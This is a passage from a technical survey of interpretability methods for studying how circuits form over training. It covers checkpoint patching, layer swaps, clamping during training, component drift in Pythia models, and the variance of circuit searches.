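Random circuits of the same size scored at most 1%. In the two arithmetic models, the original 72 heads did better than the full Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved the old circuit. But the 72 heads did not match the full fine-tuned models, and a new search found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones, so fine-tuning had also added new parts.

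Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find out which step had improved. Unlike ordinary patching, it keeps the prompt the same and takes the activation from a different model, so any effect reflects what fine-tuning changed. Inserting activations from the fine-tuned circuits made Llama-7B more accurate. They attribute most of the gain to better information about the correct object's position in the text, which helps later heads attend to it.

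Copying an activation avoids one of the problems in the grid experiment. The donor model computes the activation with its own embeddings and earlier layers, so undeveloped early layers in the recipient cannot make the transplant fail. Only the recipient's later layers have to be able to use the activation. But the activation also reflects every improvement upstream of it. A successful patch therefore shows that the old model could already use the better information, but it doesn't show that the patched head was the part that had improved.

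### Separating the writer from the reader

Activations from another checkpoint can also disturb a model simply because they are foreign to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) includes a control for this in its study of how Olmo-3-7B-Instruct adds numbers. It compares the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, with the final checkpoint, which went through two more stages of training.

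The design splits the network at a chosen layer into a "writer" (the layers before the split) and a "reader" (the layers after it), each of which can come from either checkpoint. Dalton chose pairs of sums that differed in whether a 1 carries into a particular column. Dalton ran the writer on one sum and inserted the resulting activations at a few token positions while the reader processed the other. If the reader uses the carry, it should favour the digit that the swapped carry implies.

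The control inserts the writer's activations for the reader's own sum. Let *m* be the log-probability of the digit implied by the swap minus that of the original digit. The effect of the carry is then

$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(\text{activations from the opposite-carry sum}) - m(\text{activations from the same sum}).$$

Both terms involve the same crossing between checkpoints, so subtracting one from the other removes the average disturbance. With two writers and two readers, Dalton could also test whether a checkpoint's reader responded especially well to its own writer, compared with the other checkpoint's. Training that changed the format of the carry should produce such an advantage. In a small sample of 15 pairs, patching at layer 27 gave these effects, in nats:

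| | Read by the earlier checkpoint | Read by the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by the earlier checkpoint** | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| **Written by the final checkpoint** | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Switching from the earlier writer to the final one lowered the effect by about 0.08 for the earlier reader and 0.11 for the final reader. The difference between these changes was −0.025 before rounding (confidence interval −0.084 to 0.030), so there was no sign of a change in format.

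But this null result is little evidence about whether the checkpoints' formats match, because the patch had not reliably controlled the carry even between two runs of the same checkpoint, for either checkpoint. Dalton had searched 31 layer boundaries and three lengths of text on 16 sums, then tested the best setting on 64 others. On those 64, the average effect was −0.006 nats for the earlier checkpoint and −0.016 for the final one, and the patch never produced the complete answer that the swapped carry implied.

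Dalton's swap of written reasoning worked better. Each checkpoint wrote out its working for 100 sums, and each then answered from its own working or the other's. The earlier checkpoint was 7 percentage points more accurate with the final checkpoint's working than with its own, and the final checkpoint was 4 points more accurate with its own working than with the earlier checkpoint's. Both checkpoints read ordinary text, so this transplant largely avoids the problem of incompatible internal formats. The supplied working also affected the answers. On ten sums that both checkpoints could solve unaided, the earlier checkpoint's working ended in a wrong answer. Given this working, the earlier checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final checkpoint repeated it seven times.

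The same-input control would suit the grid model of Gopalani and colleagues. A researcher could insert attention outputs from step 14,000 into the finished model, taking them from a run on either the same grid or the grid with its signs reversed. If the reversed grid's activations moved the answers in the gaps towards the reversed values, the early heads already carried usable information. Gopalani and colleagues have in effect done the positive control, because patching between the two grids worked within the finished model. If the answers did not move, it would remain unclear whether the early outputs lacked the information or held it in a format that the finished layers could not use.

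### Swapping blocks of layers

Swapping whole blocks of weights can show which part of a network is responsible for a change in behaviour. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that change a correct answer after a misleading remark such as "I believe the answer is B". They used four methods to train two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to give the same answer with and without the remark.

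Such remarks influence the answer through a known circuit of a few heads. Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their values on the prompt without the remark, which corrected 60–91% of the errors that remained after training. Resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit was therefore still active after training, and the improvement might have come from somewhere else.

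To find it, they divided the layers into four blocks: two before the circuit, one containing it and one after it. They copied the trained model's attention weights into the original model one block at a time. They tested each hybrid on questions that the original model got right without the remark and wrong with it, and that the trained model got right without it. If *h* is the share of these questions on which a model still follows the remark, the hybrid's score is

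$$\frac{1-h_{\text{hybrid}}}{1-h_{\text{trained}}}.$$

The original model scores 0 by construction, and the fully trained model scores 1. For two of the training methods, which match the model's internal activations or its attention patterns, either block before the circuit reproduced 49–73% of the improvement, while the block after it reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to work mainly by changing what reaches the circuit.

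The shares measure separate effects and do not add up to 100%. Suppose the wrong answer leads by 1 unit and each of two blocks reduces that lead by 1.5. Either block alone then corrects the answer and gets full credit, although the trained model contains both changes. A researcher who transplants a part across an abrupt transition could similarly mistake a part that is sufficient for the only part that changed.

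The original model fails on all of the chosen questions, so even a random disturbance can only raise the score. The low scores for the last block make random disturbance a less likely explanation for the two methods, but random weight changes of matching size would be a better control. One of the four methods also changes the MLPs and the output weights, and Gupta and colleagues could not locate its effect by swapping attention weights alone.

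A change in the weights can also be in a different place from its effects on the activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another, and separately exchanged activations between checkpoints at chosen positions in the prompt. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. In two models with checkpoints from each stage of fine-tuning, the answers changed during supervised fine-tuning. Exchanging layers traced this change to weights in the early layers. But from the middle of the network onwards, exchanging activations transferred the change at positions after the text but not within it.

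These findings are compatible, because early weights can change how the model processes the question that follows the text, and later layers then pass the result on. In a second task, the models judged whether statements containing a negation were true. Several of the original models did this poorly, and fine-tuning improved their answers. The weights responsible were in the middle layers, but by mid-depth the improvement was again in the activations at tokens after the statement. Moving only weights or only activations would have found a different part of the same change.

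## Holding part of the computation fixed throughout training

Tests on saved checkpoints give only correlational evidence about how a circuit forms. Suppose two parts of a circuit, A and B, both start to matter at about the same step. A may have made B easier to learn, B may have helped A, or a rising learning rate may have sped up both. Ablating A and B at every checkpoint could give the same curves in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to change one part during training and see whether the other develops differently.

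Singh and colleagues found that removing any of the weaker induction heads from their trained network hardly affected its accuracy. But when they retrained the network with only one head active in the second layer, the jump in performance came later, whichever head they kept. The extra heads had sped up learning, which no test on the final weights could reveal.

The method, called clamping, holds part of the network's computation at a chosen value throughout training, while the rest learns as usual. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control selected neurons.

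Their network was a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to predict its label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorise them and had to use the ones given earlier in the sequence. There were five possible labels. The network soon learned to choose between the two in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and stayed at that level for some time. Then an induction circuit formed and accuracy jumped to 99.99%. The network could also handle characters and pairs of labels not seen in training.

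### Three factors in a product

To work out what clamping should reveal, Singh and colleagues used a toy model that learns three vectors, *a*, *b* and *c*. Its loss depends on their product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a^*_i b^*_j c^*_k - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The starred vectors are the targets. When all three learned vectors are zero, the model is at a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions and rises in others. Moving every vector a small distance ε towards its target lowers the loss by an amount proportional to ε³. With two vectors, the decrease would be proportional to ε², so adding a third makes the plateau longer.

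When the toy model learned all three vectors together, its loss stayed flat and then dropped. Clamping *c* at its final value shortened the plateau but did not remove it. With both *b* and *c* clamped, *a* improved along a smooth exponential curve from the start.

Patching saved checkpoints takes less compute, but it does not show the same thing. Singh and colleagues inserted the finished *b* and *c* into each checkpoint of the ordinary run and recorded the loss, and the curve for *a* was still abrupt.

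For example, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are single numbers that all start at 0.1 and have targets of 1, and training proceeds in very small steps. The rate of change of *a* is then *bc*(1 − *abc*).

| Value of *a* | Time, all three learned | Ordinary loss | Loss with *b* = *c* = 1 inserted | Time, *b* and *c* clamped at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.499 | 0.405 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.492 | 0.320 | 0.1 |
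| 0.5 | 8.1 | 0.383 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.037 | 0.005 | 2.2 |

In the ordinary run, the loss with the finished *b* and *c* inserted falls by 0.085 in the first 5 units of time and by 0.315 in the next 4.5. This accurately reflects the growth of *a*, which is slow at first because *b* and *c* are small, and then fast. When *b* and *c* are clamped at 1, *a* reaches 0.9 in less than a quarter of the time.

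The checkpoint test measures how much of *a* existed at each step of the original run, so it is the more direct way to find out whether a mechanism was already present before a transition. Clamping is better for finding out what delayed the mechanism's development, because it tests whether *a* is slow to learn in itself.

The transformer showed the same contrast. Singh and colleagues gave every checkpoint of an ordinary run a perfect induction attention pattern, so that any remaining error came from copying the label. The resulting curve suggested that copying was relatively quick to learn, but the curve still had an abrupt transition. When they clamped the same attention pattern throughout training, copying improved smoothly. In the original run, the parts of the circuit accelerated together, so the paper's description of them as smoothly evolving is true only of the clamped runs.

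### Clamping an induction circuit step by step

In the main experiments, Singh and colleagues kept one second-layer head and clamped different steps of the circuit at their ideal behaviour. They report the length of each transition in iterations. An iteration seems to be one training sequence, since a whole run used a million sequences in batches of 32.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Remaining transition |
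|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | About 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped run |
| All of layer 1's part in the circuit | Matching and copying | About 75,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | None; smooth improvement |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | A small plateau, then about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching | Close to smooth |

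To clamp matching, they made the second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. To clamp copying, they turned the head's attention scores for the two labels directly into the network's output scores. Clamping layer 1 took two passes. In the first, they replaced each label with the image before it, gave the resulting sequence to the second layer, and saved the attention patterns. In the second, they applied those patterns to the original sequence.

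Perfect previous-token attention made little difference, although researchers often use that attention pattern as a progress measure for the circuit. Olsson and colleagues found that building in the previous-token step makes the transition happen earlier, which seems to conflict with this result. But their change also put the previous token's content into the key, so it is closer to clamping all of layer 1, which did shorten the transition considerably.

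From these runs, Singh and colleagues infer three interacting subcircuits:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies its content forward.
- **Matching** compares the query with the keys in the second layer to find the right label.
- **Copying** carries that label to the output.

Earlier work had concentrated on finding the right token and often assumed that copying was easy.

The best evidence for separating matching from copying comes from changes to the training data. Adding more kinds of character delayed the transition and slowed matching but not copying. Adding more labels also delayed the transition, but it slowed copying rather than matching. When only layer 1 was clamped, both changes slowed learning, so that experiment could not separate the two causes.

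The number three is less certain. A smooth curve suggests that no interacting parts remain, but it could also mean that their interaction is too weak to produce a plateau. Even copying depends on several sets of weights that multiply one another.

A mathematical analysis by Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, gives some independent support. They studied a simplified two-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero, and proved that, under idealised conditions, training can change only 19 independent quantities. In their experiments, the three that became large correspond to previous-token attention, matching and copying. When they allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed in much the same way, slightly sooner.

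They also proved that the three parts always emerge in the same order, with copying first, matching next and previous-token attention last. The parts can therefore grow at different times, unlike in the table of single numbers, where they grow together. However, the simplified model keeps each layer's output separate instead of adding it to a shared stream, and has no separate value weights in its attention layers. Ordinary transformers have more ways for parts to interfere with each other.

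### Retraining with attention from another run

A researcher can clamp a head at its ideal behaviour only if they know what that behaviour is. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by taking attention patterns from an ordinary training run. They trained an eight-layer language model with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, 64,000 in the default set-up, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the model on each person's facts using sentence patterns it had not seen with that person, so it could not succeed by memorising sentences.

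The model quickly learned which answers were plausible for each kind of fact. Its loss then stayed at the level of a perfect guesser who knows nothing about individuals, before it began to learn facts about particular people. To find out what was changing during that plateau, Zucchet and colleagues did the following:

1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints at several steps up to 16,000.
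2. They restarted training from the same initial weights.
3. For every batch, they ran one of the reference checkpoints on the same text and used its attention patterns in place of the new model's own.
4. They trained the new model while keeping the reference checkpoint fixed.

With attention patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from later in the plateau worked better than patterns from earlier in it, so the reference model's attention had been improving while its loss was flat. This is stronger evidence of hidden progress than an attention curve alone, because the improvement affected how well another model could learn. The other layers also had time to adapt to the copied patterns, which they don't have in a transplant between saved checkpoints.

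The exception to the steady improvement was that patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were significantly worse than those of the untrained network. By then, the reference model had learned to attend to words that indicate the kind of fact, such as "born in", and paid less attention to the person's name. That would have helped it predict plausible answers. But when a model gets a fact wrong, the correction passes back through its attention, so little of the correction reached the name, where the model needed to store the fact. An ablation at step 1,000 would probably show that this attention was useful, even though it made the next stage of learning harder.

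The plateau also grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests that a model may instead have to see each person several times before it can learn that the facts belong to individuals. The plateau disappeared with better attention, which is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. That evidence isn't conclusive, because the reference model had already learned about the same people and its attention patterns could carry some of that knowledge. Borrowing patterns from a model trained on different people would test this. Zucchet and colleagues also used only one random seed for the experiment, after finding little variation between seeds in ordinary training.

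### Is attention the slow part?

In the earlier two-factor example, supplying either factor in finished form removes the plateau. So if supplying finished attention removes the plateau, that doesn't show that attention was the slower part. A researcher also has to test whether supplying the other parts in finished form removes the plateau equally well.

Gopalani and Hu made this comparison in their number-adding model. When they fixed the embeddings and the query and key weights, which determine where the model attends, at their final values, the plateau disappeared. A substantial plateau remained when they instead fixed the MLP, or the embeddings and the output layer. Most of the delay therefore came from learning where to attend.

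They also altered attention more gently, by multiplying the weights on the correct positions by a constant. Multiplying by 10 made the model learn sooner, whether the change began at the start of training or at step 25, 50 or 75. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 made it learn much later. General disruption could explain why the model learned later with the smaller constants, but not why it learned sooner with the larger one.

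However, this model used linear attention, in which the weights do not have to add up to 1. Multiplying some of them by 10 also makes the attention layer's output larger, and that alone might speed up learning. Boosting randomly chosen positions by the same factor would be a suitable control.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used a version that largely avoids this problem. They raised the scores of the correct positions before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. In one task, three of 16 input bits determined each output. In the other, the model predicted successive rows of cells, where each cell depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row.

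On the second task, the plateau grew longer as the rows did, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. With the boosted scores, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every row length. The boost also let the model learn the first task almost at once. So for both tasks, the plateau was mostly a search for the right positions. Baherwani and colleagues caution that these positions were fixed, and that patterns that depend on the text's content, such as those of induction heads, may behave differently.

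### Taking the help away

A network that learns quickly under a clamp may come to depend on it. In *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network could keep an ability after losing the help it had learned with. Their two-layer transformer, which had about 35,000 weights, was given a list of keys and values and then had to return the value for one of the keys.

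Yang and colleagues added a learned bias to each attention score that depended on the distance between the two tokens. Such a bias is called a prior because it favours some solutions before training begins. A gate between 0 and 1 controlled the strength of the bias. When the network set its own gate values, it reached 77% accuracy with the bias and about 10% without it. Taken alone, that ablation might suggest that the task requires the bias. They then retrained the same architecture with different schedules for the gate.

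| Bias during training | Accuracy without the bias |
|---|---|
| Never present | 9.1% |
| Present throughout | 9.5% |
| Present throughout, then 2,550 more steps without it | 17.8% |
| Half strength, switched off at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Half strength, switched off at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Half strength until step 600, then faded to zero by step 1,050 | 73.4% |

Every network except the one that kept the bias throughout trained for at least 2,550 steps without it. Only fading the bias gradually produced a circuit that worked well alone. Several smooth schedules gave similar results, but removing the bias in two steps gave about 21%. The final conditions were the same, so the difference came from the path training took.

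Yang and colleagues conclude that the circuit took its final form after the bias had gone. They examined three of the faded runs every 300 steps. Step 1,200 was the first check at which removing a single head reduced accuracy by at least 3 percentage points, and step 1,500 was the first at which attention to the correct token was strong. The ablation result doesn't fully support their conclusion, because the fade ended at step 1,050, between the checks at steps 900 and 1,200, and the dependence on a single head could have developed before then. The attention result is clearer evidence, because attention still hadn't reached the threshold for "strong" at step 1,200, after the fade had ended.

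Gradually fading out the bias made little difference for a network that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Its error was 0.065 with the fade and 0.072 when it never had the bias. Fading seems to help when training without the bias gets stuck, but the evidence for this comes from very small models on two retrieval tasks.

### Cost and distance from the original run

A clamped run is a new training run, so it needs the training data, the code and enough computing power to repeat the training. Singh and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes about three times as much computation as a progress measure, because the network has to update its weights as well as process its inputs. Clamped networks can still take little computation to train if they learn much faster. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, ordinary runs took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and clamped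 runs took less. A researcher can reuse saved checkpoints to test a new hypothesis, whereas each new clamp requires another run.

The more serious problem is that a clamped network may learn a different mechanism. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues forced a second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label. The network still learned smoothly, by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. Ordinary training with five labels did not produce this mechanism. Fast, smooth learning under a clamp therefore does not show that the network has learned the missing part of the original circuit. Ablating and patching the clamped network's own checkpoints would help to check whether it has.

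A clamp can also remove computation that helps learning. Forcing every head in layer 1 to attend to the previous token greatly slowed learning, possibly because some of those heads normally help with copying. Weights can instead be copied from a finished network, but Singh and colleagues found that the benefit depended on whether the two networks had started from the same random weights.

A circuit that has not formed by the end of a fixed-length run might have formed with more training. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) retrained a small transformer from the same initial weights while blocking selected directions of change. Its runs stopped at 10,000 steps, and the paper acknowledges that they can't show whether the blocked networks would eventually have recovered.

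Some interventions change less of the original run. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) kept the initial weights and the order of the data unchanged, but for short periods gave more weight to tokens that an induction head could predict. Doing this too early delayed the induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming, while doing it later, for example between steps 4,000 and 4,500, made them form sooner. The effect depended on what the network had already learned, as it did with the early attention patterns in the biography experiment.

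*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) slowed the learning of one circuit by rescaling its weight updates. With the same architecture, this moved the threshold at which training produced a generalising circuit instead of a memorising one. The slowed circuit could still form, so the intervention tested the effect of its learning speed without supplying an ideal version of it.

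*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed induction copying throughout training in much larger models, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, by leaving selected tokens out of the loss. This method doesn't require knowing which heads would do the copying. But it changes what the whole network learns to predict, so any effect on another ability could come from the altered training signal or from the missing induction heads.

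## When the components themselves change during training

Most tests across checkpoints identify components by their position. If head 6 in layer 4 matters after a transition, the natural next step is to ablate head 6 in layer 4 before it. But the label only records where the head is in the network, and training can change everything else about it. Component drift is a change in which components do a job, in what job a component does, or in the directions in which it reads and writes. Each of these invites a different mistake:

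| What drifts | Result of the test | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The job moves from head X to head Y | Ablating Y at the earlier checkpoint has no effect | The mechanism did not exist yet |
| Head Y takes up a different job | Ablating Y does damage at both checkpoints | The same mechanism was there throughout |
| Head Y keeps its job but writes in new directions | A transplant of the early Y into the late network fails | The early Y computed nothing useful |

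### A job that moves to other heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked circuits over all 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, it searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on each of four tasks. It also scored the heads in those circuits for specific behaviours, such as copying names.

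In Pythia 160M, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a series, such as "12" after "11", but lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly stable. A researcher who ablated only the final model's name-copying heads at 10 billion tokens would therefore miss a head that was copying names at the time.

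The study used the indirect object task, where the model should prefer "Mary" to the repeated "John", to test whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. At the end of training, the circuit in Pythia 160M had the same outline as in GPT-2 small, except that copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the repeated name, helped the name-mover heads. The study divided this circuit into three steps, working back from the output: the name-mover and copy-suppression heads (step 1), the suppression heads that steer the name-movers (step 2) and the heads that detect the repetition (step 3).

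At each checkpoint, the study chose the heads for each step afresh, using their behaviour and the results of path patching. It then computed how much of the total effect on that step's receivers came from the chosen heads:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{chosen}} |E_{h \to R}|}{\sum_{\text{all } h} |E_{h \to R}|}$$

Here $E_{h \to R}$ is the effect of altering head $h$ along its path to the receivers $R$. In step 1, the receiver is the output.

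Once the circuit had formed, the shares stayed fairly level. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for step 1. None of them shifted dramatically when individual heads gained or lost a job. The same was true of the larger models, although they used an additional kind of head in step 3. (The 70-million-parameter model never learned the task.)

This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm persisted when the particular heads changed, but it doesn't rule out other changes. A share can stay the same while the total effect grows or shrinks. The criterion for step 3 was also lenient, because a head qualified with an above-average score on either of two attention measures. The measurements began only once every type of head in the finished outline had appeared, so they could not detect a different algorithm earlier in training. Dahiya and Blondin found signs of such an algorithm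 in Pythia models, where information at the second "John" initially pushed the models towards the wrong name.

### A head that changes its job

When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, the output of some attention heads encodes that task. Researchers call this encoding a function vector, because inserting it into a run without useful examples can make the model do the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models and followed both kinds through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models.

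The induction score measures how much attention a head gives to the right token in a repeated random string. The function-vector score uses prompts with ten examples whose answers have been shuffled. It measures how much the model's score for the right answer rises when one head's output is replaced with its average output on prompts with correct answers.

Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads began as induction heads, with early induction scores comparable to those of specialised induction heads. Those scores then fell as the function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

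Accuracy on tasks with examples began to improve around when the induction heads appeared. Ablating one of the changing heads could therefore lower accuracy both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, and the two results would look like one mechanism getting stronger.

It is less clear that these heads stopped performing induction. They may have kept that function and added another, in which case their induction scores fell because they now spread their attention over more positions. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But they ran that experiment on finished models. It shows that function-vector heads can matter without a high induction score, but it doesn't show what the changing heads did during training. Ablating those heads at every checkpoint, on both repeated random strings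 and tasks with examples, would show when each function began and ended.

The late rise in function-vector scores is ambiguous too. A head gets a high score only if later layers can use the vector it supplies. Some heads may have encoded the task long before step 16,000 but scored low because later layers couldn't use their vectors yet.

Heads that perform two functions can also mislead a researcher who studies only the finished model. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt more than ablating random heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, this difference almost disappeared in models with more than a billion parameters. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads still mattered more than function-vector heads for Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss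 early and late in a passage.

### A head that writes in new directions

Suppose an early component writes useful information into the residual stream with strength 0.2, along a direction *u*. In the late network, the component that uses this information reads along a direction *r*, and it responds only to the part of the stream that lies along *r*. Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. Transplanting the early component into the late network then yields

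$$r \cdot (0.2\,u) = 0.2\cos\theta.$$

| Angle θ | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.20 |
| 30° | 0.17 |
| 60° | 0.10 |
| 90° | 0 |
| 120° | −0.10 |

At 90 degrees, the result is the same as if the early component had written nothing. At 120 degrees, the component appears to do harm. Yet the component could be contributing its full 0.2 in its own network, where the reader may be perfectly aligned with it.

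Large angles arise easily in a wide residual stream, because the cosine of the angle between two random directions in a stream of *d* numbers is typically about 1/√*d* in size. With 64 numbers, that is 0.125, so a transplant between unrelated directions would yield about 0.025, with a random sign. Rotating *u* and *r* together leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a network can change the directions it uses without changing its output.

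Singh and colleagues saw how much these directions matter when they trained a small two-layer transformer from three different random seeds. All three networks developed working previous-token heads in layer 1. They then froze each network's trained layer 1 and trained a new layer 2 on top of it. The new layer 2 always started from one particular network's initial weights, and it learned much faster on that network's layer 1 than on either of the others. All three versions of layer 1 did the same job, so the likely explanation is that they wrote their results in different directions.

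A transplant between seeds should be even harder, because a transplanted component has to work at once, whereas the new layer 2 had time to adapt. The experiment is somewhat more encouraging for checkpoints from a single run. The finished layer 1 still suited its own layer 2's initial weights, so the initial weights seem to have influenced which directions training settled on. But layer 2 learning quickly is a weaker result than a component working immediately, and the evidence comes from three seeds of one small model.

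Changes of direction affect transplants, as well as linear probes trained on one checkpoint and applied to another. They don't affect an ablation or a keep-only test, because the reading and writing components belong to the same checkpoint. A same-input control measures how much activations from another checkpoint disturb the network in general, but it can't recover a signal that the late reader misses.

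### Circuits chosen with hindsight

The hindsight bias in the modular-addition tests also applies to heads. A researcher who takes the candidate mechanism from the final model will miss heads that were part of it earlier in training but later dropped out.

For example, suppose head X adds 2 to the logit difference early in training and head Y adds 1. By the end, X adds nothing and Y adds 3. The total contribution is 3 at both checkpoints, but the final circuit contains only Y, so tracing that circuit back to the early checkpoint would make the mechanism appear to have tripled in strength.

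Real networks contain such heads, including the early induction heads in Pythia 1B and OLMoE that later lost the induction pattern. In Singh and colleagues' finished network, removing layer 1's direct contribution to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so a circuit drawn from that network would omit this route. At earlier checkpoints, the same removal showed that the direct route helped reduce the loss.

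Comparing earlier circuits with the final one can also make training look more directed than it was. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the circuits at successive checkpoints overlapped increasingly with the final one. A set of heads that changed at random would show the same trend, because fewer changes separate a late checkpoint from the final one. Rising overlap is therefore weak evidence that the final circuit was taking shape early in training.

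Choosing the circuit at the early checkpoint reverses the bias because it leaves out heads that join later. Combining the early and late circuits covers both groups, but ablating a larger set of heads tends to do more damage regardless of their function. The random heads used for comparison therefore have to match the combined set in number and layer.

### Searching for the circuit again at each checkpoint

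A researcher can avoid hindsight by running a new circuit search at every checkpoint, but this works worst just before a transition. If the model can't yet do the task, a search for the smallest circuit that keeps 80% of its performance has little performance to preserve. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* acknowledges that circuits found at early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful.

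The search for circuits is also unreliable. That study used EAP-IG, an automatic method that estimates the importance of each connection by moving gradually from one prompt to another and tracking how sensitive the output is to that connection. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) examined how EAP-IG's results change when the prompts vary but the model stays the same. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured how many connections the resulting circuits shared.

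Their own method, CEAP, gives more weight to the stages of the move in which a connection's activation changes most. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. However, CEAP's circuits can still differ when the task is reworded. When Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on matching verbs to their subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and hardly any between them. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different wordings of the same task. A change of template between checkpoints could therefore be mistaken for component drift.

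*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* used only 70 prompts for the indirect object task, so search noise may account for some of the changes it found between circuits at neighbouring checkpoints. Repeating the search at a single checkpoint would show how much. If two searches of the same checkpoint find circuits that share 60% of their connections, a 60% overlap between circuits from different checkpoints is not evidence of drift. The head that stopped copying names at 30 billion tokens is safer evidence of change, because the study measured its copying directly from its weights.

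Even a reliable difference between two circuits does not necessarily mean that the model computes the answer differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, with three runs of each search. The prompts differed only in how common their tokens were. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches with tokens of similar frequency. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency range also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by the circuits for most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

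Their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and confirmed by ablation that six of these networks used different components for each rule. Using the same procedure, they then found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The copying result is therefore less likely to be due to insensitive tests.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend testing each circuit under every condition. For checkpoints, this means running the early circuit's list of connections in the late network and the late circuit's in the early network, with each network keeping its own weights. The test should also keep only the connections that the search selected. In their experiments, keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which hid the differences they wanted to measure.

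### Following a role

Another option is to select heads by their behavior at each checkpoint, wherever they are in the model. In the indirect object task, for example, a researcher might choose the heads that attend most strongly to the correct name. This takes little compute and works well when a function moves from one head to another, but a head can attend to the correct name without helping to produce the answer.

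Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested this in three fully trained language models with about a billion active parameters. In Pythia 1B, ablating the five heads that attended most selectively to the correct name raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the improvement may be due to chance. But there was no sign that accuracy depended on those five heads. Ablating heads that attend to the previous token cut accuracy from 90% to about 8%.

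The most important kind of head also differed between models. In OLMo 1B, ablating the previous-token heads raised accuracy by 6 points, while ablating heads that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 32. A kind of head that matters in one model may therefore not matter in another, and the same could be true of two checkpoints far apart in training.

The Pythia 1B result is compatible with *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, which attributed most of the direct effect on the output to name-mover and copy-suppression heads. That study chose its name-mover heads by what their weights copy and by their measured effects, while Xu chose heads by attention alone. The two also measured different things. A set of heads can account for most of the direct effect even if removing some of them doesn't lower accuracy, especially if other heads can do the same work.

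Attention patterns are therefore useful for finding candidate heads, but each candidate needs its own ablation at each checkpoint. Xu's comparison with ten random draws of heads from the same layers is a good template for that test, except in the first two layers, where ablating random heads can also do a lot of damage.

### Learning features that span checkpoints

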